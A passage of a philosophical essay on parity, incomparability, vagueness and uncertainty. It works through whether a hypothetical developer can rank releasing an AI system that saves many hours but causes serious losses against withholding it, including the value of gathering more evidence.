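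This makes parity less mysterious. Suppose one board member prefers R because so many people would save time, and another prefers W because of the 200 people who would be harmed. If both preferences are permissible, R and W are on a par, and neither member has made a mistake. Both must still prefer R+ to R. But the first member may prefer R+ to W and the second may prefer W to R+, so the improvement does not make release better than withholding.

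The account also distinguishes parity from incomparability. A person can prefer one option, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have no attitude that ranks them. If only the last is permissible, the options are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz note that the account allows 15 relations. There is one for each combination of the four attitudes that could be permissible, and at least one attitude must be. Four of the 15 permit a preference in either direction, so there are four kinds of parity. Some of the others are neither parity nor any of the familiar relations. For instance, it might be permissible to prefer W or to be indifferent, but not to prefer R.

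Chang is sympathetic to this approach, but she notes in *Hard Choices* that it assumes the contested view that values should be understood through the attitudes that fit them. Someone who thinks we ought to prefer R+ because it is better, and not the other way round, could accept Rabinowicz's account of which preferences are permissible and still want to know what makes them permissible.

### A range of exchange rates

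A simple model makes the idea more exact. Suppose that no single exchange rate between saved hours and serious losses is correct, but that any rate from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per loss is permissible. The net value of a release at a given rate is

net value = hours saved − (rate × number of serious losses).

W's net value is zero at every rate. In the model, one option is better than another if its net value is higher at every permissible rate, and the two are equally good if their net values are the same at every permissible rate. If neither option is better and they are not equally good, they are unranked.

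At the lowest rate, R's 200 losses offset 20 million of its 50 million hours, so its net value is +30 million. At the highest rate, they offset 100 million hours, so its net value is −50 million. R is therefore unranked with W. R+ saves a million more hours, so its net value ranges from +31 million to −49 million, and it is also unranked with W. But R+ is better than R, because its net value is a million hours higher at every rate. The model thus reproduces all the judgements in the small-improvement argument.

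It also shows why the improvement makes so little difference. R breaks even with W at 250,000 hours per loss, and R+ breaks even at 255,000. Only someone whose rate lies between those figures would favour W over R but R+ over W. For release to be better than W at every permissible rate, it would have to save more than 100 million hours, over twice what R saves, without causing further losses.

Reducing the number of losses can also settle the matter. The table keeps the time saved at 50 million hours.

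| Serious losses | Net value at 100,000 hours per loss | Net value at 500,000 hours per loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +45 million | +25 million | Release is better |
| 200 (R) | +30 million | −50 million | Unranked |
| 400 | +10 million | −150 million | Unranked |
| 600 | −10 million | −250 million | Withholding is better |

Release is better at every permissible rate if there are fewer than 100 losses, and withholding is better if there are more than 500. A developer that accepts the model can therefore rank many releases without an exact exchange rate.

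We have to compare options at the same rate, not just by their highest and lowest possible values. The ranges for R (−50 million to +30 million) and R+ (−49 million to +31 million) overlap almost entirely, so someone who compared only the ranges might conclude that the two are unranked. Chang (2005), in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity. Comparing rate by rate avoids the mistake about R and R+, but it defines the relation between R and W in terms of ordinary "better" and "worse" at each rate. Chang regards parity as a basic relation, so she need not accept that the model describes parity.

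On Rabinowicz's account, R and W are on a par in this model, provided that people may form their preferences using any permissible rate. They are also on a par by a definition that Carlson builds from "better than" alone. In one of its several variants, two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than the first and almost better than the second. "Almost better" can mean that the third option is not better than the second, but anything better than the third would be. Here the third option is a release that saves exactly 100 million hours and causes 200 losses, which is better than R. It is not better than W, since the two tie at the highest rate, but anything better than it would be better than W at every rate.

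Carlson does not argue that any options are on a par, and he relies on Chang's chaining argument to show that options that meet his definition are comparable. Raz could accept the same arithmetic and still call R and W incomparable. Parfit's imprecise comparability fits the model most naturally, because Chang describes it as measurement with fuzzy units or with an indeterminate range of precise units.

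### What could fix the limits of the range

The limits of 100,000 and 500,000 are invented, but any range that extends below 250,000 and above 255,000 leaves both R and R+ unranked against W. The limits matter more for releases with far fewer or far more losses.

Obvious cases only place the limits somewhere between one hour and a trillion hours per loss. Firm judgements about particular releases narrow this down. A developer that is certain that 50 million hours outweigh 80 losses must reject every rate of 625,000 hours or more per loss. If it is also certain that 800 losses outweigh 50 million hours, it must reject every rate of 62,500 or less. This method makes the developer's judgements consistent and extends them to new cases, but it can't justify the judgements it started from, because the developer drew the range to fit them.

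The lower limit may have some independent support in how much the victim loses. Suppose someone dies with 50 years left to live. She loses about 290,000 waking hours, of which full-time work would have taken up about 100,000. It would be hard to defend a rate at which her whole life counts for less than the work she could have done in it. For a less serious loss, such as a long illness, the lower limit could be much lower.

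An upper limit is harder to find. A death also harms the victim's family and friends, and many people think that a severe harm to one person matters more than the same number of hours spread over millions. If 50 million users save an hour each, nobody gains much, and some people would conclude that no number of such gains can outweigh a death. If that view is permissible, the range has no upper limit, and in the model, a release that causes even one death can never rank above withholding. On Rabinowicz's account, the limits depend on which preferences are permissible, but we need a separate moral argument to show which ones are.

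The limits are probably not sharp either. In the model, a release with 99 losses is better than W and one with 100 is unranked with it, but it is hard to believe that a single loss could always make that difference. If the upper limit is vague, it will be unclear whether some releases with around 100 losses are better than withholding or unranked with it. R, with 200 losses, would remain unranked unless the upper limit was less than half of what the model assumes.

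## Whether the ranking is only vague

Some philosophers think that vagueness explains the whole range in which releases are unranked against withholding, not just its blurred edges. On their view, either R is better than W, or W is better than R, or the two are equally good, but the word "better" is too vague to settle which. If they are right, the small-improvement argument fails, and we need neither incomparability nor parity to explain why R and W are hard to rank.

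### Borderline cases and sharpenings

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and some we couldn't classify even by counting their hairs. Comparative words have borderline cases too. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), the philosopher John Broome asked whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge and suggested that there is no determinate answer.

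Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, analyses such cases using supervaluation theory, which holds that a vague word has many acceptable exact meanings, or sharpenings. The line for "bald" might fall at 10,000 hairs on one sharpening and at 10,001 on another. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and definitely false if false on every sharpening. "He is bald" is neither definitely true nor definitely false of a borderline man. But "he is either bald or not bald" is definitely true of him, because he falls on one side of the line or the other on every sharpening.

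Broome's analysis fits the earlier model, in which any exchange rate from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per serious loss was permissible, though he does not discuss AI. Suppose that each of these rates is a sharpening of "morally better". R is better than W at some rates and worse at others, so "R is better than W" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But at every rate R is better than W, worse than W or equally good, so it is definitely true that one of the three relations holds. The ranking of R and W is therefore indeterminate, whereas in the earlier model the same variation across rates meant that they were unranked.

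### What happens to the premises

The small-improvement argument has three premises: (1) neither R nor W is better than the other, (2) R+ is better than R, and (3) R+ is not better than W. Premise 2 is true at every rate. The table shows whether premises 1 and 3 are true at different rates.

| Hours per serious loss | R compared with W | R+ compared with W | Premise 1 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
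| Below 250,000 | Better | Better | False | False |
| Exactly 250,000 | Equally good | Better | True | False |
| Between 250,000 and 255,000 | Worse | Better | False | False |
| Exactly 255,000 | Worse | Equally good | False | True |
| Above 255,000 | Worse | Worse | False | True |

Premises 1 and 3 are indeterminate, since each is true at some rates and false at others. But no rate makes both true, so the premises are definitely not all true together. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reach the same conclusion about small-improvement arguments in general in *The case for comparability* (2022).

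Vagueness would also explain why the argument's premises seem true. We might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, and mean only that neither description definitely fits. Similarly, R is not definitely better than W, W is not definitely better than R, and R+ is not definitely better than W. Removing "definitely" from these claims gives the argument's premises, but the claims with "definitely" are weaker and don't show that R and W are unranked. Johan Gustafsson, among others, has also traced the argument's appeal to indeterminacy. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives can produce.

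As further evidence, Dorr and colleagues note that philosophers state these examples cautiously. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two painful ordeals is worse, and Chang wrote that we "rationally judge" neither of two careers to be better. This evidence is weak, because philosophers hedge for many reasons.

Their more serious worry is that the argument proves too much. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be silly to object that they can't be equally good because teaching one extra class would have made one candidate's CV better than the other's. One explanation is that "equally good" can express a coarse or a fine standard, depending on the conversation. A board may use a coarse standard to compare R with W, on which neither is better, and then switch to a finer one to compare R with R+. On this explanation,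 no single standard makes all the premises true.

### The collapsing principle

Even if vagueness explains some hard comparisons, "better" might also leave some options unranked. Broome's original argument was meant to rule out this combination.

Releases that cause 200 serious losses can be ordered by the hours they save. Those that save very few are definitely worse than W, and those that save enough are definitely better. If some in the middle are definitely unranked with W, they form a zone with a lower edge, where releases stop being worse than W, and an upper edge, where they start being better. Since "better" is vague, both edges should be blurred.

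Consider a release on the upper edge. It is definitely not worse than W, and it is a borderline case of being better. Broome finds this puzzling, because the release has some claim to be better than W, while W has no claim to be better than the release. One would expect this advantage to be enough to make the release better. He generalised the thought as the collapsing principle:

*If X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.*

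The principle implies that the release on the upper edge is definitely better than W, so that release is not a borderline case. The same reasoning rules out borderline cases at the lower edge. An unranked zone would therefore need sharp edges, which is hard to believe given how vague "better" is. Broome concluded that there is no such zone and that all the releases in the middle are borderline cases.

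Luke Elson found a counterexample that Broome now accepts. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle then leads to a contradiction:

1. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, because a country that isn't large is never better than another.
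2. It is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, because France might count as large.
3. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better than Ireland. But France is better than Ireland only if France is large, so France is definitely large.
4. France is definitely not better than China, because nothing is better than a large country. It is not definite that China is no better than France, because France might not count as large.
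5. By the collapsing principle, China is definitely better than France. But this is so only if France is not large, so France is definitely not large.

Broome replies that the example is highly contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Dorr and colleagues offer a less contrived one. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at some point it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is definitely false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle then implies that the statue is definitely heavier, even though it is indeterminate whether it is.

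These examples refute the principle, but they don't show that vagueness and unranked options can occur together, because every sharpening ranks Elson's countries and weights can always be ranked. Carlson and, later, Andersson and Herlitz pointed out that a weaker principle survives Elson's example and still rules out unranked options. It requires only that Y be definitely better than X or equally good. Broome sees no independent reason to believe this weaker principle. Carlson had already argued, in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), that the original principle was too doubtful to support Broome's conclusion.

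Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a model that already allows for unranked options. On his account, value relations depend on which preferences are permissible, and it can be vague whether a preference is permissible. For instance, either preference between R and W might be definitely permissible, but it might be vague whether one may still prefer W to a release that saves 100 million hours.

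Broome's second argument is from gradation. If the middle releases are borderline cases, R+ is better than W on more sharpenings than R is, so the extra million hours bring release closer to being better than W. If both releases were definitely unranked with W, neither would be better than W on any sharpening, and it is less clear how R+ would be closer. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive. A defender of unranked options could similarly count rates, and say that R+ is better than W at more of the permissible rates than R is.

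The case for vagueness does not depend on either argument. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues without the collapsing principle that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about hard comparisons. Everyone accepts that "better" is vague, so if he is right, those who believe in unranked options need a further reason to believe in them.

### Do hard comparisons feel like borderline cases?

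In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases both in how they strike us and in how we can resolve them. When a man is borderline bald, anyone willing to call him bald should be about equally willing to say that he isn't. But in a hard comparison, we may be inclined to say that one option is not better than the other without being similarly inclined to say that it is.

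We can also settle borderline cases by drawing a line. If a survey needs a count of bald men, researchers may pick any reasonable number of hairs as the cutoff, and researchers who pick different cutoffs don't really disagree. Chang thinks drawing a line in a hard comparison would leave a real question unanswered. This seems true of R and W. If a board adopted a rate of 240,000 hours just to get an answer, the 200 people who would suffer could fairly ask why that rate was right.

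Dorr and colleagues reply with two series of careers, one in law and one in music, each improving gradually from bad to excellent. The series interlock, so that each career seems neither better nor worse than its neighbours in the other series. It also seems wrong to say of any two neighbours that one is a good career and the other isn't. But if no neighbours differed in this way, an excellent career at the top could be good only if the bad one at the bottom were good too. So some neighbours must differ, and we can't tell which because "good" is vague. Yet the mistaken judgement that none differ feels the same as the judgement that neither neighbour is better, and drawing an arbitrary line for "good" is no easier than drawing one for "better". If so, neither that feeling nor our reluctance to draw a line shows that a comparison is free of vagueness.

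High stakes may explain some of this reluctance. A court might have to decide whether a borderline injury was "serious" when years in prison depend on the answer. "Serious" is plainly vague, but the judges would argue about the case and consider a coin toss unacceptable. The board's reluctance to pick a rate is therefore compatible with vagueness, though it doesn't show that vagueness explains it.

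### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

Under supervaluation, it is definitely true that R is better than W, worse than W or equally good, but none of these three claims is definitely true by itself. This is odd, since an "or" statement is normally true because at least one of its parts is true.

Epistemicism avoids this result. It holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know, such as an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If "morally better" is vague in the same way, there might be one correct exchange rate, perhaps 231,000 hours per loss. R would then be better than W, even though nobody could know it. The hypothetical developer already knows the consequences for certain, so the ignorance would be about the exchange rate.

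Many people find epistemicism hard to believe, because nothing in how we use the word "better" seems to favour 231,000 over 231,001 as the cutoff. Its defenders accept an exact cutoff to keep the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false.

In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) conclude that if epistemicism is true, options in small-improvement cases are comparable. In the developer's case, premise 1 or premise 3 would then be false, but the developer could not find out which. They argue that epistemicism would also rule out parity, even if vagueness were not the source of the hard cases. They add that their account has an advantage when it is unclear whether a comparison is hard.

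But sharp boundaries alone do not guarantee a ranking. Releases that save between 20 million and 100 million hours might all be unranked against W, and that range might have exact limits that nobody can discover. To rule this out, an epistemicist also needs to show that R and W are a borderline case of "better", or give some other reason to think that every pair has a ranking.

### An argument from the meaning of comparatives

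Dorr and colleagues offer a reason of this kind that applies to every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "healthier", "funnier" and "better". Their principle, Comparability, states that of any two things, one must be at least as F as the other, provided that each is at least as F as itself. The condition excludes noncomparable pairs, such as the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower with respect to height. R and W are not such a pair, so Comparability implies that one is better than the other or that they are equally good.

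Their first evidence is that people readily accept three patterns of inference:

- x is not as F as y, so y is more F than x.
- x is no more F than y, so y is at least as F as x.
- x is no less F than y, so x is at least as F as y.

If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. This kind of inference fails if R and W are unranked. Someone who thinks they are unranked has to say that R isn't as good as W and that W isn't as good as R, which sounds like a contradiction. The inference seems just as good with made-up adjectives, so it appears to depend on what "as" and "more" mean. Other relations, such as parthood, don't support this kind of inference. If my carburettor isn't part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburettor.

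A defender of unranked options could say that we find the inferences convincing because comparing two things presupposes that they can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. Someone who says what Ryan would do if his Ferrari broke down presupposes that he owns one. But a teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A−, without presupposing that the papers can be ranked.

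Comparability also conflicts with Rabinowicz's account of value, but Dorr and colleagues have a separate reason for rejecting that account. Suppose we may prefer W to R or be indifferent between them, but may not prefer R to W. On Rabinowicz's account, W is then at least as good as R, and R is not at least as good as W, but W is not better than R. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this, but Dorr and colleagues think that meeting the first two conditions is just what it is for W to be better than R.

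### Strong Monotonicity

Their second argument uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. Like Comparability, the principle applies only to things that F can sensibly describe.

It seems obvious that any good option is better than any option that is not good, but this creates a problem for the small-improvement argument. Suppose R+ is good and R is not. If W is good, it is better than R. If W is not good, R+ is better than W. Either way, W cannot be unranked with both. The argument needs W to be unranked with both, so it fails whenever the small improvement turns an option that is not good into a good one.

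But the options are hard to rank at that line for the same reasons as elsewhere. Suppose some legal career is unranked against both a clarinettist's career and the same career with $10 more in salary. Then we should be able to find a similar legal career for any other pair of clarinettist's careers $10 apart, including a pair that straddles the line. The same reasoning applies to the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". Someone who accepts Strong Monotonicity and believes in unranked options must therefore hold that they occur only in narrow bands between these boundaries, and Dorr and colleagues see no good reason why they would.

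*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. The range of exchange rates suggests one way to resist Strong Monotonicity. On this approach, a release is good if and only if it is better than withholding at every permissible rate. A release that saves 50 million hours and causes 90 losses is good, because it comes out 5 million hours ahead even at the highest rate. A release that saves 200 million hours and causes 410 losses is not good, because it falls 5 million hours short at that rate. But at the lowest rate, the larger release has a net value of 159 million hours and the smaller one only 41 million. So neither release is better than the other at every rate, even though only the smaller one is good.

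Dorr and colleagues could answer that the larger release is merely not *definitely* good. If each rate is a way of making both "good" and "better" precise, then on every rate that makes one release good and the other not good, the good one is better. So the example shows that people can consistently reject Strong Monotonicity if they already think that options can be unranked when permissible rates disagree, but it gives nobody else a reason to reject it.

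The argument from language is also limited because, as Dorr and colleagues accept, people can give a comparative a special meaning that breaks Comparability. Logicians do this when they call one claim "stronger" than another if it entails the other. A developer could similarly define "better" as "better on every reasonable weighing" and find that neither R nor W is better in that sense. The dispute is about whether R and W are also incomparable in overall moral value.

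### What the developer may do

This matters for conduct. Suppose that R and W are the only options and that the developer ought to choose one if and only if it is morally better than the other. Broome uses this principle as a minimal link between value and duty in cases where value determines what one ought to do. He also counts an option as permissible unless one ought not to choose it. With only two options, release is therefore wrong exactly when withholding is better.

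If R and W are unranked, neither is better, so both choices are permissible. If the ranking is vague, release is permissible at rates up to 250,000 hours per loss and wrong at higher rates, so neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely wrong. If epistemicism is true and there is one correct rate, one choice is right and the other wrong, unless that rate is exactly 250,000. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) argue more generally in *Consequences of comparability* that there is almost always one thing we ought to do.

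If the options are unranked, the developer can truthfully tell the people harmed by R that withholding would not have been better, but if the ranking is vague, it can say only that withholding was not definitely better. On the epistemicist view of vagueness, withholding may in fact have been better, and the developer's defence is that nobody could have known.

Someone who thinks there is a right answer that she can't know may want to avoid the worse mistake, but which mistake looks worse depends on the unit. If the correct rate is 100,000 hours per serious loss, withholding gives up a net benefit worth 30 million hours. If it is 500,000, releasing does net harm worth 50 million hours. Wrongly releasing therefore looks worse in hours, but wrongly withholding looks worse in serious losses, where the same benefit and harm are 300 and 100. A developer that wants to be cautious would first have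 to justify using one of these units.

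## Missing information that looks like a gap in value

The hypothetical developer has so far known exactly what each option would do. A real developer has to estimate how many people a release would harm, and this uncertainty alone may prevent it from ranking its options. The inability to rank them is an evidence gap if more facts would remove it, and a value gap if it would remain even when the developer knew all the facts. A board may not be able to tell which gap it faces, but the difference affects what it should do next, because research can close only an evidence gap.

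### Chang's arguments against ignorance

In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls ignorance perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of why choices are hard, and gives two arguments against it. She accepts that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but argues that their ignorance isn't what makes the choices hard.

One argument relies on the diner's authority over her own taste, which leaves no hidden ranking of the pie and the sorbet for her to discover. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, doubts that people have this authority even over taste. Suppose you take one sip each of a porter and a Belgian tripel and judge that the tripel tastes better. By the time you finish both glasses, you think the porter is better and that your first judgement was a mistake. If your first judgement had made it true that the tripel tasted better, it could not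 have been a mistake, and you would have to say that your taste had changed. Chang can partly answer this because she allows for a margin of error, and a judgement based on one sip may fall within it. But a wider margin also leaves more room for a ranking that the diner has missed.

We may have special authority when we compare beers, but a developer has none over the morality of a release. Moon points out that we lack such authority over most moral values. Even if only pleasure and pain mattered morally, each of us could speak with authority only about our own. The strangers whom a release would harm know more than the developer about how bad their losses are, but they have no special authority over how those losses compare with the time it would save other people.

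Chang's other argument is that people can sometimes be practically certain that two options are unranked, even without the diner's authority. In an example from her earlier work, which Moon examines in detail, a philosophy department is choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea. The committee members read everything both have written, argue about it and consult outside opinion. They all conclude that neither has shown more philosophical talent and that the two are not equally talented. Anyone who thinks that one of the three usual relations must hold has to say that all these careful people are wrong, and explain why people keep making the same mistake.

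Moon replies that the committee could know every fact about the candidates and still not know how their qualities combine. Bad grammar usually makes a novel worse, but it makes *Huckleberry Finn* better, because Twain uses it to capture how his characters speak. Confidence makes someone a better teacher up to a point, and a worse one beyond it. If values interact in such complicated ways, we should not be surprised if experts sometimes fail to see their combined effect. Agreement among the experts would be good evidence against such a failure only if they agreed for the same reasons and such agreement were common, and Moon doubts that we know it is.

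A developer's board is in a weaker position than the hiring committee to rule out ignorance. Its members may not know whether saving 50 million people an hour each matters as much as saving fewer people the same total time, or whether 200 losses are worse when they all fall on one town. They may also agree because they all stand to gain from a release. If the board wrongly concludes that it faces a value gap, it may stop looking before it finds evidence that the release would be harmful, and other people will suffer the harm. It therefore needs to be very confident before it rules out ignorance.

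### The case for ignorance

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, defends the view that Chang rejects. He argues that for any two good things, either one is determinately better or they are determinately equally good, and that some goods seem unranked only because we don't know how they compare. This is a claim about value, so it does not depend on any theory of vague words.

Forrester argues that the rival views have more to explain. Suppose that each release in a series saves 50 million hours, but with a growing number of serious losses. If every release can be ranked against withholding, release stops being better at a single point. If some are unranked, there are two boundaries, one where release stops being better and another where withholding starts to be better. In the earlier model with a range of exchange rates, these fell at about 100 and 500 losses. He thinks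 nobody can explain why such boundaries fall where they do, so having two is worse than having one. His other argument is that only ignorance adequately explains some facts about which goods appear to be unranked.

The first argument gives his view only a small advantage, since he still can't explain one boundary. His answer to examples about taste is more useful here. Even if you know which drink tastes better to you now, you may not know which is better for you overall, because that also depends on effects on your future that you can't predict. What is morally better depends on effects on other people too.

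Moon thinks both sides are too confident. He argues that when two options seem unranked, we should usually be unsure whether they really are or whether we just don't know the ranking. This is a reasonable attitude towards R and W when the 200 losses are certain. But Moon sets aside ignorance of ordinary facts. A developer lacks many such facts, and this can make two options seem unranked even when the values involved pose no difficulty.

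### A case with no value gap

To see how, suppose the developer knows that the correct exchange rate is exactly 200,000 saved hours per serious loss. R still saves 50 million hours, but the developer no longer knows how many losses it would cause. It would cause 50 if the safeguards hold and 600 if attackers get round them. With 50 losses, R is worth 50 million − (50 × 200,000) = +40 million hours. With 600, it is worth −70 million. Withholding is worth zero, so one option is much better than the other, but the developer doesn't know which.

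If *p* is the probability of 600 losses, the expected value of R in millions of hours is

40 × (1 − *p*) − 70 × *p* = 40 − 110*p*.

This is zero when *p* is about 36.4%. Release has the higher expected value below that figure and withholding has it above.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that the probability is between 20% and 60%. On one natural rule, an option is better on the evidence if its expected value is higher at every probability in that range. By this rule, neither R nor W is better than the other. The improved release, R+, saves 51 million hours and leads to the same unknown number of losses as R.

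| Probability of 600 losses | Expected value of R | Expected value of R+ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18 million hours | +19 million hours |
| 36.4% | about 0 | about +1 million hours |
| 60% | −26 million hours | −25 million hours |

R+ is better than R at every probability. But R+ breaks even with W at 37.3%, which is still well inside the range, so on the evidence it is not better than W. The developer can truthfully make all three judgements in the small-improvement argument, even though its exchange rate is exact and one option is in fact better. So a board cannot conclude that it faces a value gap just because an extra million hours does not help it decide.

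The distinction between objective and subjective betterness in Greaves's *Cluelessness* helps to explain this. One act is objectively better than another with respect to consequences if its consequences are in fact better. It is subjectively better if its consequences have higher expected value, given the probabilities the agent assigns when she decides. Greaves does not discuss AI release, and her definition of subjective betterness needs some adjustment when the agent has a range of probabilities. But the developer's three judgements are about what is better on its evidence. They show that R and W are unranked on that evidence, which leaves open whether the actual consequences of one are better.

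### Why not settle on one probability?

Someone might reply that the developer should act on its best estimate. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions*, a forum post, similarly recommends that people facing choices with far-reaching effects estimate how the important variables are related, use the resulting probabilities to calculate each action's expected value, and choose the action with the highest. The post also quotes Greaves's alternative suggestion that rational agents must sometimes have imprecise credences, meaning that a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents their beliefs.

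A single estimate is a problem for the developer because a small change in it can reverse the decision. At 35%, R is better than withholding by 1.5 million hours, and at 38% it is worse by 1.8 million. If the developer cannot tell from the evidence which figure is more accurate, the decision depends on which one they happen to choose. This objection does not apply when the evidence supports a narrow estimate, as it might for a minor update to a system that people have used for years.

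Another way to get a single number is to apply the principle of indifference, giving equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Greaves defends this kind of reasoning for what she calls simple cluelessness. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and even which children they conceive. Those children's lives will have far larger effects than the help you gave. These effects won't cancel out, because the expected size of a sum of many independent, random gains and losses grows with the square root of their number. But you have no reason to think that any particular one of them is more likely if you help than if you don't. They therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

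Releasing an AI system must also change who meets whom, and the developer can ignore this for the same reason. It can't treat the 50 and 600 losses that way. If it gives each of those two outcomes a probability of 50%, withholding is favoured by 15 million hours. But it could instead list three ways in which the safeguards might hold and one in which they fail. If it treats those four possibilities as equally likely, the probability of 600 losses is 25%, and release is favoured by 12.5 million hours. Greaves calls this the problem of multiple partitions, and illustrates it with a book of unknown colour, where the possibilities can be divided into "red or not red" or into many separate colours.

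The developer also has evidence about its safeguards that points both ways. Perhaps testers broke them twice in a month, but the company has since hired a better security team. This resembles what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where the principle of indifference does not apply because the considerations on each side are not symmetrical. Philosophers disagree about whether imprecise probabilities are the best way to describe it. In *Simplifying Cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) accepts that the phenomenon is real and important but sketches an account without them, partly because there are so many competing theories of how to choose when probabilities are imprecise.

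### Supposing that the facts are known

A developer can tell an evidence gap from a value gap by supposing that it knows the facts and then comparing the options again. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, does this with Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the student would still find the choice hard even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. If so, missing information about the consequences does not explain the difficulty.

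The developer can carry out this test without knowing the real facts. It can list the answers an investigation might give and ask, for each one, whether it could then rank R and W. With the exchange rate fixed at 200,000, release is better if there would be 50 losses, and withholding is better if there would be 600. Every possible answer produces a ranking, so the developer has only an evidence gap.

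The result for these two answers stays the same if we restore the range of permissible rates, from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per loss. Release is better at every rate in that range if there are 50 losses, and withholding is better at every rate if there are 600. A developer can therefore be quite unsure of the right exchange rate and still face only an evidence gap.

But suppose the investigation could also show that there would be 200 losses. R and W would then be unranked, as in the original case, and the developer would face a value gap. The same is true of any figure from 100 to 500. If a study narrowed the estimate from "50 to 600" to "150 to 400", the developer would learn a good deal about its system, but R and W would be unranked at every remaining figure, so further research into the number of losses could not rank them.

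Which facts the investigation supplies also matters. Suppose only 50 and 600 losses are possible, and a careful study shows that the probability of 600 is exactly 40%. The expected value of R is +23 million at 100,000 hours per loss and −85 million at 500,000. The two options are still unranked on the evidence, even though the probability is now precise. To rank them, the developer would have to find out whether the safeguards will hold.

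The disagreement between Chang and Forrester shows a limit of the test. The test supplies the consequences of a release but not the correct exchange rate, if there is one. A developer that still can't rank R and W after learning that there would be 200 losses may face a value gap or may not know the rate. No further fact about the system, its users or its victims would show which.

A comment on *incomparability implies nihilism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a different difficulty. Any real choice has countless effects, and the worry is that if we saw all of them in detail, we would almost certainly find the options incomparable. According to the principle of reflection, you should believe now what you know you would believe after getting better evidence, so we should already accept that the options are incomparable. If this were right, the test would find value gaps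 nearly everywhere.

An example shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose a developer may release system A or system B, but not both. One would have the same consequences as R, and the other would save no time and harm nobody. On the evidence, each is equally likely to be the harmful one. If the developer knew which was which, it could not rank them, since it would be comparing R with the equivalent of W. But without that knowledge, both choices offer the same even chance of the same two outcomes, so they are equally good on the evidence. If A would save an extra 1,000 hours whatever else happened, A would have the higher expected value at every exchange rate. The developer should then prefer A, although it knows that the full facts would leave the two unranked. A developer can therefore use the test to learn what research could settle, but it must separately compare the options on the evidence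 it has.

### What it is worth to find out

When the test reveals an evidence gap, the developer can estimate how much it should be willing to give up to close it. Suppose the fixed rate is again 200,000 hours per serious loss, and the probability of 600 losses is at the break-even point of 36.4%. Without more information, releasing and withholding both have an expected value of zero. If the developer could first learn the number of losses for certain, it would release in the 63.6% of cases where there are 50, gaining 40 million hours, and withhold in the rest. The information therefore has an expected value of 0.636 × 40 million, or about 25.5 million hours, which is equivalent to preventing about 127 serious losses at the same rate. This is also about 25 times the value of the extra hours that R+ saves, so the developer would do far better to study its safeguards than to make the product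 slightly more useful.

Perfect information is worth the most at the break-even point. It is worth 14 million hours if the probability of 600 losses is 20% and 16 million if the probability is 60%, so it is worth at least 14 million hours anywhere between those probabilities. The developer therefore doesn't need a precise probability to see that the information is valuable.

Real investigations make mistakes. If a test of the safeguards gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not they will hold, it is worth about 15.3 million hours at the break-even point. Investigations also take time. Suppose that the benefits and losses all come evenly over one year, and that a perfectly reliable study would take the first three months. If the safeguards turn out to hold, waiting for the study gives up a quarter of the benefit and leaves 30 million hours. If the probability of failure is 20%,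 the expected value of waiting is 24 million hours, against 18 million for releasing at once. If it is 60%, waiting is worth 12 million hours, and withholding for the whole year is worth nothing. Waiting is better than both alternatives at every probability from 20% to 60%, even though R and W are unranked on the evidence.

This depends on whether the study can answer the question. Some relevant facts, such as how attackers will adapt, may become clear only after release. A limited release can provide some of this evidence, though people may be harmed during the trial. This evidence was one reason OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

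### Uncertainty about moral theories

A developer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, uses fish to illustrate how this differs from uncertainty about facts. Whether fish feel pain is an empirical question, and whether their suffering is as bad in itself as a human's is a normative one. In the release case, research could show how many people will be harmed, but not how much their losses matter compared with saved time.

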